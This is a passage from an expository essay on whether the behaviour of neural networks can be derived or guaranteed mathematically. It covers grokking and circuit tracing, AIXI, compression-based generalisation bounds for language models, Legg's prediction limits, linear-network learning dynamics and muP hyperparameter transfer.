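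### A network that learned to add

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, ran removal and replacement tests on a small transformer. Its task was addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, where 100 + 50 gives 37 because the count returns to 0 after 112. The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113²) possible questions.

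The network soon answered all its training questions correctly but did badly on questions it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Nobody had programmed the network with a method for adding, so the team examined its parameters to find out what it had learned.

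It had learned to add by rotation. The steps are these:

1. Turn each number into an angle. For frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle.
2. Combine the two angles with school trigonometry: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar formula for the sine.
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.
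4. Do this for several frequencies and add up the scores.

The network needs several frequencies because, with only one, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is too low by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores only about 1.4.

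Nanda and colleagues then tested this account. They found that 433 of the network's 512 hidden units each closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency, and they replaced those units' outputs with the formulas. The loss rose by 3%, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.48 × 10⁻⁷, and accuracy did not change. When they kept only the parts of the hidden units' outputs that matched the formulas for a + b, the loss fell by 77%, which means the parts they removed had been making the network's performance worse.

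The removal tests supported the same conclusion. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the network's final scores made it perform much worse, while deleting everything else cut the loss by 70%. In another test, deleting the ten directions in the hidden units' activity that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

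In Loosemore's example the meaningless part is vital, but here it was slightly harmful.

The result also shows why R can be a poor guide. With L₀ at 5.27, an algorithm with a loss of 0.001 would recover 99.98% of the performance, although its loss would be about 4,000 times that of the original. Comparing the losses directly is more convincing here. A sceptic could still object that the theory supplied the form of the formulas, but the team fitted the numbers in them to the units of the trained network that they replaced.

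Loosemore could accept all of this and still claim some support from the order of events. The researchers worked out how the network operates only after training had produced it, and a person asked to design an adding machine would be very unlikely to start with cosines. Nanda and colleagues also say they could not have predicted when the network would begin to generalise.

They did find that the change inside the network was less sudden than the improvement in its answers. The loss of a version that used only the five frequencies started to fall long before the full network did well on unseen questions. The rotation method formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the memorised answers still dominated. The jump came when training removed the memorised material. But the team knew which five frequencies to track only because it had examined the finished network, so it could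 not have used this measure to predict the jump in that first run.

Later work has tested whether the account holds for other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in a very different network, which answers the sums by generating images. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that researchers who changed the training settings got qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task, and that some simpler networks used every available frequency, while Nanda's used five. Success in a replacement test on one network is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both give the right answers.

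Even the division between a useful method and leftover memorisation is partly an assumption. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) relies on it to separate the two contributions to the loss, and presents the claim that nothing else in the network matters much as a hypothesis.

Understanding the method can lead to predictions, though. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) notes that a standard network can memorise sums in many ways that don't involve rotation. It predicts that networks designed to have less of this freedom will skip the long memorisation phase. One design limits the size of the network's internal numbers, and another makes it treat a + b and b + a alike.

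The paper extends the experiment to multiplication. The same method could work there because every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 on a 113-hour clock, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents on a 112-hour clock. The designers use this derived fact about the task to choose the network's structure, which is a small case of the formal, top-down approach. However, they already had a worked answer from an earlier network.

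### Inside a large language model

Unlike language, addition on a clock has a clean theory and right answers that people knew before they looked inside the network. The AI company Anthropic has tried something like the replacement test on its own language models.

A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things. To address this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a substitute for the blocks that process each token separately and left the attention blocks unchanged. The substitute contains millions of "features", few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or the first letter of an acronym.

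In a test model with 18 layers, the largest substitute chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easy ones. A 50% match rate is far better than chance but far worse than the result for clock addition.

Errors can accumulate from layer to layer, which makes the figure hard to interpret. If the substitute had 17 layers and each independently had a 96% chance of preserving the right choice, the chance that all of them did would be 0.96¹⁷, or about 50%. Real errors are not independent, so this example shows only that a poor overall score is compatible with a good understanding of the parts.

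To study a particular prompt, the team adds correction terms equal to the difference between the substitute and the original. These terms make the outputs match exactly, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee that the two work in the same way. Nobody can interpret the correction terms, so they could contain something like Loosemore's 1%.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. The tracing suggested that it first identifies the state as Texas and then finds the capital of Texas, although a more direct route from Dallas to Austin also operates. To check this, the team suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California ones,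 and the model answered Sacramento.

This is good evidence because the explanation implied a specific result that the researchers could have failed to get. They also decided how to label and group the features before measuring the effects. The prediction is close to what Yudkowsky asked for in 2005, a better-than-random guess about an observable outcome, though it came from examining the inside of a mind rather than from a general theory of complex systems.

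In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and the team says that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The team also studied how the model writes rhyming couplets. In about half of the poems, it found features for a rhyme word such as "rabbit" active before the line had begun, which suggests planning. For the other poems, it could not tell whether the model had not planned or the method had missed the planning.

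The method also fails the shortcut test, because researchers use it to explain an output after the model has run, and this takes more work than the run itself. The connections that apply to every prompt would be more useful to a designer. Ameisen and colleagues used them to understand how the model adds small numbers, but often found them harder to interpret.

Loosemore's opponents can point out that larger substitute models matched the original model more often, so better tools may shrink the unexplained part. If the match levels off and the unexplained part proves essential, there will be a real example of what Loosemore's story describes. If the match approaches 100%, the unexplained part was detail that earlier tools had missed, but people would still need to be able to understand the substitute. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and the diagram for a single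 prompt often contains tens of thousands of connections even after the team has removed the minor ones.

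## Mathematical guarantees about learning

One group of replies to Loosemore uses theorems that hold for any learner, whatever its mechanism, so nobody has to examine a trained network's internals. If people know how well a machine fits its data and how simple a rule it has learned, they can bound its future errors without deriving its global behaviour from its local rules.

### An ideal predictor and an ideal agent

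The most ambitious of these theories is Solomonoff induction, AIXI's method of weighting programs by their length. Its input is the string of bits observed so far, which could encode weather records or a novel. It discards every program whose output does not begin with that string and lets the rest vote on the next bit. A string x gets the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

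where |p| is the program's length in bits. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, puts it another way in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). M(x) is the probability that a universal computer's output starts with x if fair coin tosses supply the program.

The main guarantee has a short proof, at least for sequences that involve no chance. Suppose a program of K bits generates the sequence.

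1. That program always agrees with the observations, so the weight of the observed string never falls below 2^(−K).
2. The method predicts whichever next bit has more weight. If it is wrong, the bit that actually came had no more than half of the weight, so the weight of the observed string at least halves.
3. The weight starts at no more than 1, so it can halve at most K times.

The method therefore makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence runs. It needs no information about where the sequence came from.

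No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. If someone wrote a program for it, a slightly longer program could run that program and always output the opposite of its prediction. The predictor would then be wrong about every bit of a sequence that a program generates, which the proof above rules out. The predictor can't be computed because of the halting problem. There is no general way to tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far will eventually print the right bit and should count toward the prediction.

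AIXI extends the method from predicting to acting. Its candidate programs represent possible environments, which take in the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. AIXI keeps the programs that agree with its history and calculates how much reward each plan would earn in each of them up to some horizon. It then averages the results with the same weights and takes the first step of the plan with the highest average. AIXI is incomputable too. Hutter defined a version limited to programs of l bits that run for t steps, but each decision takes about t × 2^l steps, which is over 10³⁰ for programs of 100 bits.

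The guarantees for AIXI are also weaker, because an agent sees only the results of what it tries, and some mistakes are permanent. Hutter proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every computable environment and better in at least one. In 2015 he and Jan Leike showed that every agent, however foolish, meets this standard, and that an unlucky choice of universal computer can make AIXI stick to a bad policy.

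AIXI is the formal, top-down approach in its purest form. One of Hutter's accounts of it, listed in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), is subtitled "A mathematical top→down approach". AIXI gives a designer an exact statement of the goal and a reason to prefer short explanations. Yudkowsky used it for the first of these purposes when arguing against Loosemore. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *The New AI* attributes the field's long neglect of such theories partly to their reputation for needing too much computation. It also reports progress on feasible variants, including a system that learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks.

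The ideal leaves out nearly everything that worried Loosemore. It does not specify parts that could do the job in a reasonable time, and it takes the reward as given. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes such formal accounts of intelligence as "idealizations amenable to study" rather than as foundations of the field.

### Counting hypotheses

A more modest theorem applies to machines that people can build. Suppose a learner chooses a rule, or hypothesis, from a finite set H that someone fixed before seeing the data, and the chosen rule gets all m training examples right. The examples must be independent and come from the same source as future cases. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error rate on future cases is at most

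(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m

where |H| is the number of hypotheses and ln is the natural logarithm. To see why, take a bad rule whose true error rate is above ε. The chance that it gets m independent examples right by luck is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any bad rule in H is so lucky is then at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

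If each rule takes 100 bits to write down, H has 2¹⁰⁰ members and ln|H| is about 69.3. For δ = 0.01 the other term is 4.6, so after 10,000 examples the error rate is at most 73.9/10,000, or about 0.7%. The proof doesn't depend on how the learner found its rule, whether by logic, gradient descent or many of Loosemore's competing concept-builders.

However, the theorem does not guarantee that a learner will find a rule that fits. Its bound is also useless for large networks. A network with 1.65 million parameters of 32 bits each can be in any of 2^52,800,000 states. If it learns 50,000 images perfectly, the bound on its error rate is about 73,200%, but an error rate cannot exceed 100% anyway. The bound would not drop below 100% until the network had learned more than 36 million images.

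### Networks that memorise noise

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network of roughly these dimensions in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, a paper that convinced many researchers that the standard theory was inadequate. The network had 1,649,402 parameters and learned from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as ships and frogs. It learned all the training labels and then classified 86% of new photographs correctly, without any of the usual measures against memorising. The team next replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the network again in the same way. It still reached 100% on the training set but classified only 9.78% of new photographs correctly, about the same as guessing.

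Any guarantee that depends only on what the network can represent must apply to both runs. One run had a 90% error rate on new photographs, so no such guarantee can be useful for the other. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that proving that training will fit the data does not help either, because training also fit the random labels.

Researchers responded with bounds that depend on the parameters that training actually reaches, such as how far they have moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested some of these bounds on networks that read handwritten digits. As the number of training examples m increased, the networks' error rate fell roughly as 1/m^0.43, but the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as much data, the error rate fell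 by nearly two-thirds while the bounds became almost five times as high.

Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed examples in which proofs by uniform convergence fail. Such proofs work by showing that training error is close to true error for every hypothesis in a set at once. In the examples, gradient descent produces classifiers that are almost always right about new cases. Yet for each training set, a classifier learned from a specially altered copy gets nearly all of the original wrong. A uniform bound must cover that pairing of classifier and training set, so it is nearly useless even if the set of hypotheses contains only good classifiers. They add that uniform convergence might still work when training includes an explicit penalty on the parameters, such as weight decay.

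For a while, then, neural networks looked like a case in which the mathematics of learning had failed just as Loosemore would have expected.

### Weighing a network by its file size

Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that researchers had been using the wrong part of the theory. (He is not the Michael Wilson who debated Loosemore.) The simple bound treats every hypothesis in H alike. An equally old version lets people assign each hypothesis h a prior weight P(h) before they see the data, with weights that add up to no more than 1. For n examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

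true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The penalty now depends on the weight of the hypothesis the learner chose, rather than on how many it could have chosen. Wilson compares this with fitting a polynomial to points while penalising high powers more than low ones. The result is a line if the points lie on one, but it can curve if a line doesn't fit them.

He sets the weights using Solomonoff's idea that shorter programs should count for more. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that reproduces a given network, but it is at most the size of a compressed file of the network. If the file has C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. A researcher can then compute a guarantee simply by training the network, compressing it, measuring the compressed network's training error, and putting that error and C into the formula.

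Suppose a network that fits 50,000 photographs perfectly could be compressed to 5,000 bits. With δ = 0.01, its true error rate would be at most 19%. Bounds for real networks are in the same range. Wilson reports that Lotfi and others showed in 2022 that a network with millions of parameters had an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with at least 95% probability.

The random-label experiment is no longer a problem with this formula. A list of 50,000 random labels from ten classes contains about 166,000 bits of information. A network that reproduces all of them must contain that information, so its file can't be much smaller. Putting 166,000 bits into the formula gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 107%, which guarantees nothing. This is the right result, because the network has learned nothing general.

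Wilson also disputes the common view that networks generalise because of something peculiar to gradient descent. He cites experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until they found some that fitted the data. The resulting networks did about as well on new cases as trained ones. If he is right, a designer can change many details of the training rule without losing generalisation. This counts against Loosemore's expectation that apparently unimportant details of a mechanism may be vital, though only for networks that already fit their data.

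### Guarantees for language models

Researchers began using compressed size to obtain such bounds in about 2018, according to *Bound to Disagree* (2026). Bounds for language models were harder to obtain, partly because the words in a document are not independent. The first informative ones treated each document as a single example, and worked only for models compressed so heavily that their text was ungrammatical.

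*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to count individual tokens, which are far more numerous. The study used 1.2 trillion tokens of text and versions of Meta's Llama 2 models that store each parameter in 2 bits. The table gives the guaranteed limits.

| Model | Loss, in bits per token | Wrong first choice of next token |
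|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | at most 4.28 | at most 47.5% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | at most 4.51 | at most 47.9% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | at most 6.39 | at most 58.3% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The largest model predicts text best but has the weakest guarantee. At 2 bits per parameter, the smallest model takes up about one bit for every 86 tokens of text, and the largest about one bit for every nine.

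Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, improved the theorem and applied it to models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation. In their illustration of a typical case, the training loss is around 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the loss on new text is at most 1.8 nats higher. Random guessing from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11 nats. The training loss is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and the loss on new text to choosing among at most about 45.

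Most of that 1.8 comes from the size of the file, so better compression helps directly. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, avoid storing the parameters at all. They record how to train the model again:

1. A "teacher" model learns from real text, while a "student" starts from a state that anyone can reproduce.
2. The student generates numbered candidates for its own next batch of training text, using a known random seed.
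3. The teacher picks one candidate, in such a way that its choices are distributed like text the teacher would have written itself.
4. The file records the number of the chosen candidate, and the student trains on that text.

Anyone with the seed and the list of numbers can rebuild the student without the teacher. The numbers take up little space when the two models nearly agree, because one of the student's early candidates is usually acceptable.

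The result is close to one bit per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, reducing the bits per parameter from 4 to 1 cuts the largest term in Finzi and colleagues' formula from about 1.5 nats to 0.4. Qiu and colleagues obtained the best guarantees so far for models with billions of parameters, and these became tighter as the models grew. Larger models even needed shorter files than small ones to reach the same loss. However, the guarantee covers only the student, not the teacher. The team calculated the files' lengths without producing the files, because finding the right candidates would take far too long.

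Other papers extend the approach. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the concepts a model draws on instead of its parameters, and adds an allowance for the errors of a substitute built from those concepts. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies adapting a model by rewriting its instructions. There are 50,000²⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so ln|H| is only 216. By the simple bound, a prompt that works on 1,000 examples will fail at most 22% of the time, but with 200 examples the bound guarantees nothing. The paper therefore uses prior weights to get informative results from little data. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) provides such guarantees for models trained by trial and error on problems with checkable answers.

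These results show that people can guarantee some things about a machine without deriving its behaviour from its parts. But they can calculate these guarantees only after training, when there is a model to compress. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained why trained models contain so little information, and Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to favour simpler solutions. A designer with a new kind of machine would therefore have to build it to find out whether it compresses well.

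Testing a network on new data often gives a better guarantee than the compression bounds do. If someone tests a finished network on 10,000 photographs not used in its training, its true error rate is, with 99% probability, at most 1.5 percentage points above the measured one. The same mathematics proves this, with a single hypothesis in H. Loosemore could welcome that guarantee, since it comes from building a system and measuring it. The compression bounds are useful mainly because they help explain why networks do well on such tests.

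All of these guarantees concern averages over cases from the same source as the data. The guarantees for language models are even narrower. Lotfi and colleagues' theorem covers only how well a model would predict, on average, a newly drawn next token after passages from the text used to compute the bound. A machine that acts in the world changes what it will see next, so its later cases may not come from the same source as the data. A low average error also doesn't rule out a rare disaster.

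### A limit from inside the formal camp

In 2006, between Loosemore's first emails and his paper, Shane Legg proved that formal theories of learning have a limit of their own. Legg was then working with Hutter and later co-founded DeepMind. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, he asked whether a computable method could be nearly as simple and general as Solomonoff's. He allowed the candidates unlimited time and data, and counted a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stopped making mistakes.

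For any computable predictor, including a computable version of Solomonoff's, a slightly longer program can run it and output the opposite of each prediction, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that can learn every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits must therefore be at least about n bits long itself. Legg also proved that some predictors barely longer than this can learn all of those sequences.

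His second theorem concerns proof. For any consistent formal system that can express such claims, there is a level of n beyond which it cannot prove of any predictor that it has this power, even though the claim is true of infinitely many. The argument resembles Chaitin's work on unprovable statements:

1. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one that some predictor can learn every sequence of complexity n, and then outputs that predictor.
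2. This program has a fixed length apart from the number n, which takes few bits to write down. For n = 1,000,000, about 30 are enough.
3. If it ever succeeded, it would be a short description of the predictor. But the first theorem implies that the predictor has no description much shorter than n bits.
4. For large n this is a contradiction, so the search never finds a proof.

Legg estimated that reasonable formal systems reach the limit when n is around 1,000. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". Loosemore was telling the same community something similar.

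The concession is narrower than it looks, because "complex" means something different in the two arguments. Legg measures complexity by the length of the shortest description, so a long list of random digits is highly complex even though nothing about it is hard to understand. Rule 30 can be described in eight bits, but there is no known shortcut for predicting its behavior. A proof that powerful predictors need long descriptions therefore does not show that they are tangled or impossible to derive. A person also does not have to write the long description, since a short training program can produce one from data. Legg's theorem does not conflict with the compression bounds either, because a model of 14 billion bits is very long by Legg's standard but small relative to 1.2 trillion tokens.

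The unprovable claims also concern sequences that nobody will ever encounter. Legg showed that one simple predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all but finitely many bits. Sequences that require complex predictors must therefore keep exceeding that limit, which is already about 10³⁰ steps for the hundredth bit. The simple predictor is itself impractical, because it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. Legg wrote that a theory of realistic learners would probably have to restrict both the sequences and the predictors, and perhaps consider how quickly the predictors learn, which makes the analysis much harder.

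## Mathematical predictions of how neural networks train

Guarantees that cover every learner are loose partly because they have to allow for very bad ones. Some researchers instead study what a neural network typically does. They start from the training rule and try to calculate averages and totals, such as the loss, while ignoring most of what happens to individual parameters. This is coarse-graining, which physicists also use when they calculate the pressure of a gas without following every molecule.

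In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that this research is growing into a science, which they call learning mechanics. (The lead author is Jamie Simon, not Herbert Simon, who wrote the watchmaker parable, or Jonathan Simon, who reviewed Landgrebe and Smith's book.) They point out that nothing about training is hidden, since people write the rule that changes the parameters and can record every parameter at every step. Theory is hard because there are so many parts and they interact in complicated ways.

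The paper offers five lines of evidence that a theory is on its way:

- **Solvable cases:** mathematicians can work out the whole course of training for some simplified networks.
- **Limits:** networks often become easier to analyse as some quantity, such as the number of units in a layer, grows towards infinity.
- **Empirical laws:** some measured totals follow simple formulas, as with scaling laws for the loss.
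- **Theories of hyperparameters:** these are the settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate, and researchers can sometimes calculate how one should change with another.
- **Universal behaviour:** quite different networks can end up alike. For example, image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

Some of these results fit Loosemore's argument. He expected complex systems to have regular global behaviour, and he said that systems with different local rules often show the same patterns. He would therefore have predicted empirical laws and universal behaviour, which count against him only if someone derives them from the local rules. The solvable cases, the limits and the theories of hyperparameters are stronger evidence against his argument, because they start from those rules.

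Simon and colleagues also set standards for the theory they want. It should start from the basic description of training and eventually explain its own assumptions. It should make exact predictions that experiments can check, and cover the training process, the network's internal representations and its final parameters together. It should also be simple enough to give insight, useful to engineers, and explicit about where it fails. They think parts of such a theory exist, but not the whole.

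### Sudden stages from a smooth rule

During training, a neural network's error often stays level for a long time and then drops quickly. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives this behaviour for networks whose units only add up their weighted inputs and pass on the total. Two layers of such units can't compute anything that one layer couldn't, but training them is still nonlinear, because the weights in each layer affect how fast the weights in the other change.

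Take one feature of the data, such as the fact that animals with feathers tend to have beaks, and let s be the strength of that association. In the simplest case the network represents it with one weight in each layer, a and b, so its strength in the network is u = ab. Training lowers the error ½(s − ab)². If the steps are small, the slopes of this error give

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

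where τ sets the time scale and is larger when the learning rate is smaller. If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, so a² and b² are both u. The rate of change of the product ab is then

τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − ab) = 2u(s − u)

If the strength starts at u₀, the solution is

u(t) = s / [1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)]

and the network has half learned the feature, with u = s/2, at time

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

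Suppose τ is 1 and every feature starts with a strength of 0.001. A feature with s = 3 is half learned at time ln(2,999)/6, or about 1.33. One with s = 1 is half learned at time ln(999)/2, or about 3.45. The table shows the progress of a network that has to learn both.

| Time | Strength of the s = 3 feature | Strength of the s = 1 feature | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 9.99 |
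| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 9.88 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 7.98 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.002 |

The error barely changes at first, then falls sharply between times 1 and 2, even though the rule is smooth throughout. While a feature is weak, it grows in proportion to its strength, so the stronger one doubles about every 0.12 units of time. It needs about ten doublings before it affects the error much, and most of the visible change comes in the last few.

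The formula explains plateaus and drops that researchers had seen in simulations long before 2013. It can also predict the whole learning curve without a training run, because anyone can calculate s from the data before training starts. Within its narrow setting, the derivation therefore passes the shortcut test. It is also a small counterexample to the idea that parts which adapt to one another nonlinearly must be impossible to analyse. Saxe and colleagues succeeded because they found a description of the weights in which the features do not interfere with one another, and Rule 90 is solvable for a similar reason.

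Real networks break nearly all of the assumptions. Their units are nonlinear and their inputs are correlated, whereas the formula requires uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. Their starting weights are random, not chosen to keep the features separate or the two layers balanced. The training steps may also be too large to treat as continuous motion.

Saxe and colleagues tested their formula on a nonlinear network trained on 32 items, each with 1,000 properties generated from a branching family tree. The formula was still a reasonable approximation, though they warned that this was likely to depend on the problem. Nobody knows how to list a language model's features and their strengths in advance. Simon and colleagues list finding a general solvable model of deep, nonlinear learning as one of the field's open problems.

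These predictions have a faint connection with intelligence. According to *Neural networks* (2023), deep linear networks reproduce several patterns in how children's concepts develop, such as learning broad distinctions before finer ones. The match is only qualitative, however. The network always ends at the best linear fit to the data that the size of its hidden layer allows, which a statistician could have calculated directly. The theory adds the order and timing of the steps toward that fit.

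### Tuning a large model on a small one

A learning rate that is too low wastes computation, and one that is too high can make training fail. Developers usually try several, but training a very large language model 20 times is too expensive. They would rather tune a small model and copy its settings to the large one, but this fails when the network is set up in the standard way. In one example from *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Greg Yang, Edward Hu and others, widening the layers of a simple image classifier from 256 units to 8,192 changed the best learning rate by roughly a factor of ten.

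The cause is how totals grow with width. Each unit in a hidden layer adds up n products of a weight and an input, where n is the width of the previous layer. Suppose each input is about 1 in size. The initial weights are random, so positive and negative products mostly cancel, and the total grows only as √n. A training step moves the weights in directions that match the inputs, so the effects of the changes add up instead of cancelling, and their total grows as n.

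Language models usually train with Adam, a method that moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step, whatever the gradient's size. With η = 0.001, one step can change a unit's total by about 0.26 if the network's width n is 256, and by about 4.1 if n is 4,096. To keep the change the same size in the wider network, the designer must divide η by 16.

That is wrong for other parts of the network. The embedding, which turns each token into a list of numbers, looks the list up in a table and doesn't sum over the width. If designers lower the learning rate everywhere, a wide model barely learns its embedding, and if they leave it alone, the hidden layers blow up. The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, therefore uses a separate rule for each kind of layer:

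- In the hidden layers, the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n.
- In the embedding, it stays the same.
- In the last layer, the starting weights are smaller than usual, with a variance proportional to 1/n² instead of 1/n.
- In the attention blocks, the scores that determine how much weight each token receives are divided by d instead of √d, where d is the length of the lists that a head compares.

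These rules came from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks. Depending on how the designer scales the weights and learning rates, the internal features of such a network usually either hardly change during training or keep developing. The first case is easy to analyse but unlike the networks people use. μP produces the second. If training approaches a definite pattern as the width grows, the best settings should stabilise too, so a small model and a large one can share them.

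For the largest test in *Tensor Programs V*, the team tuned the settings of a model with about 40 million parameters and a width of 256. They then used those settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096, without tuning the larger model. The search took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model beat the published 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 overall and was comparable to the 13-billion-parameter version.

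The team retrained the original model for a fair comparison with the μP model, but mistakenly gave it a different kind of attention. The μP model also kept failing for numerical reasons until they trained it with more precise arithmetic than the original had used. The loss on held-out text was 1.98 for the μP model and 2.03 for the retrained one, and some of that gap may come from these differences. The team did not try other settings at full size, so nobody knows how close theirs were to the best.

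Still, μP is the closest thing in this field to an advance prediction. The theory came before the large experiment, and the team fixed the settings before the run. But they predicted only that the settings would work well, and did not predict a value for the loss.

Copying settings from a small model to a large one is useful only if the two have nearly the same best settings but behave differently, because otherwise there would be no reason to train the large one. The team described the best setting as a "coarse" variable that settles quickly as width grows, while the function the network computes settles much more slowly. They found this difference odd and could not explain it.

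Later work has cast doubt on the explanation. In *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024), the best learning rate did not carry over from the smallest model to larger ones when training used weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, as standard libraries apply it. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) suggest a reason in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*. μP assumes that training steps line up with a layer's inputs much better than the weights do, and that this advantage grows with width. In their language models, the advantage disappeared soon after training began.

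Another version of weight decay, which does transfer well, cancels μP's scaling after the start of training. Kosson and colleagues therefore think μP works mainly by making the start of training gentler. They got much of the same benefit by raising the learning rate more gradually at the beginning.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested all 16 combinations of the changes that distinguish μP from the standard method. Nearly all of the benefit came from setting the embedding layer's learning rate high enough. Their models had up to about a billion parameters, and they ran each configuration only once.

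Their finding is hard to square with *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), in which Zhou, Xing and colleagues report that giving the embedding its own learning rate made no real difference. This team also tested μP against a formula that they had simply fitted to smaller runs:

η = 38.4588 × N^(−0.2219) × D^(−0.3509)

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. By this formula, doubling the data lowers the best learning rate by about 22%. Models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters did better on knowledge tests with the fitted rate than with μP. μP's worse results may be due to the extensions Zhou and colleagues had to make to apply it to deeper models, longer training and a different architecture. Fitted formulas can also be inaccurate for large runs, where *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026)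 reports that the best learning rate is higher than a straight-line extrapolation on a logarithmic scale predicts.

Mathematicians have proved less about μP than its success might suggest. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Soufiane Hayou with the first formal proof that the best learning rate carries over between networks of different widths, and the proof covers only linear networks. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) says that rigorously establishing when μP will work is a challenging problem.

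Loosemore could fairly say that a rule that works for reasons other than those in its derivation is closer to a good rule of thumb. His opponents could reply that nobody would have thought of this rule without the theory. In any case, the rule helps a developer choose a learning rate that trains the model efficiently, but not predict which abilities the model will have.

### Training at the edge of stability

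Gradient descent also has a regularity that theorists did not predict. It involves the sharpness of the loss, which is its curvature in the direction where it curves most. In a valley with the shape ½Sx², where S is the sharpness and x is the position relative to the bottom, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηS, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.01 and S is 150, the multiplier is −0.5, so the position switches sides at each step but gets closer to the bottom. If S is 210, the multiplier is −1.1, and after 50 steps the position is more than 100 times as far from the bottom as at the start. The distance grows whenever S exceeds 2/η, which is 200 here.

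In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and others measured the sharpness during training and found that it rises to 2/η and then hovers there, whereas on this reasoning successful training should stay below that boundary. The network swings from side to side, and the loss repeatedly rises for a while but falls over the long run. The researchers called this regime the edge of stability and noted that existing theory could not explain it.

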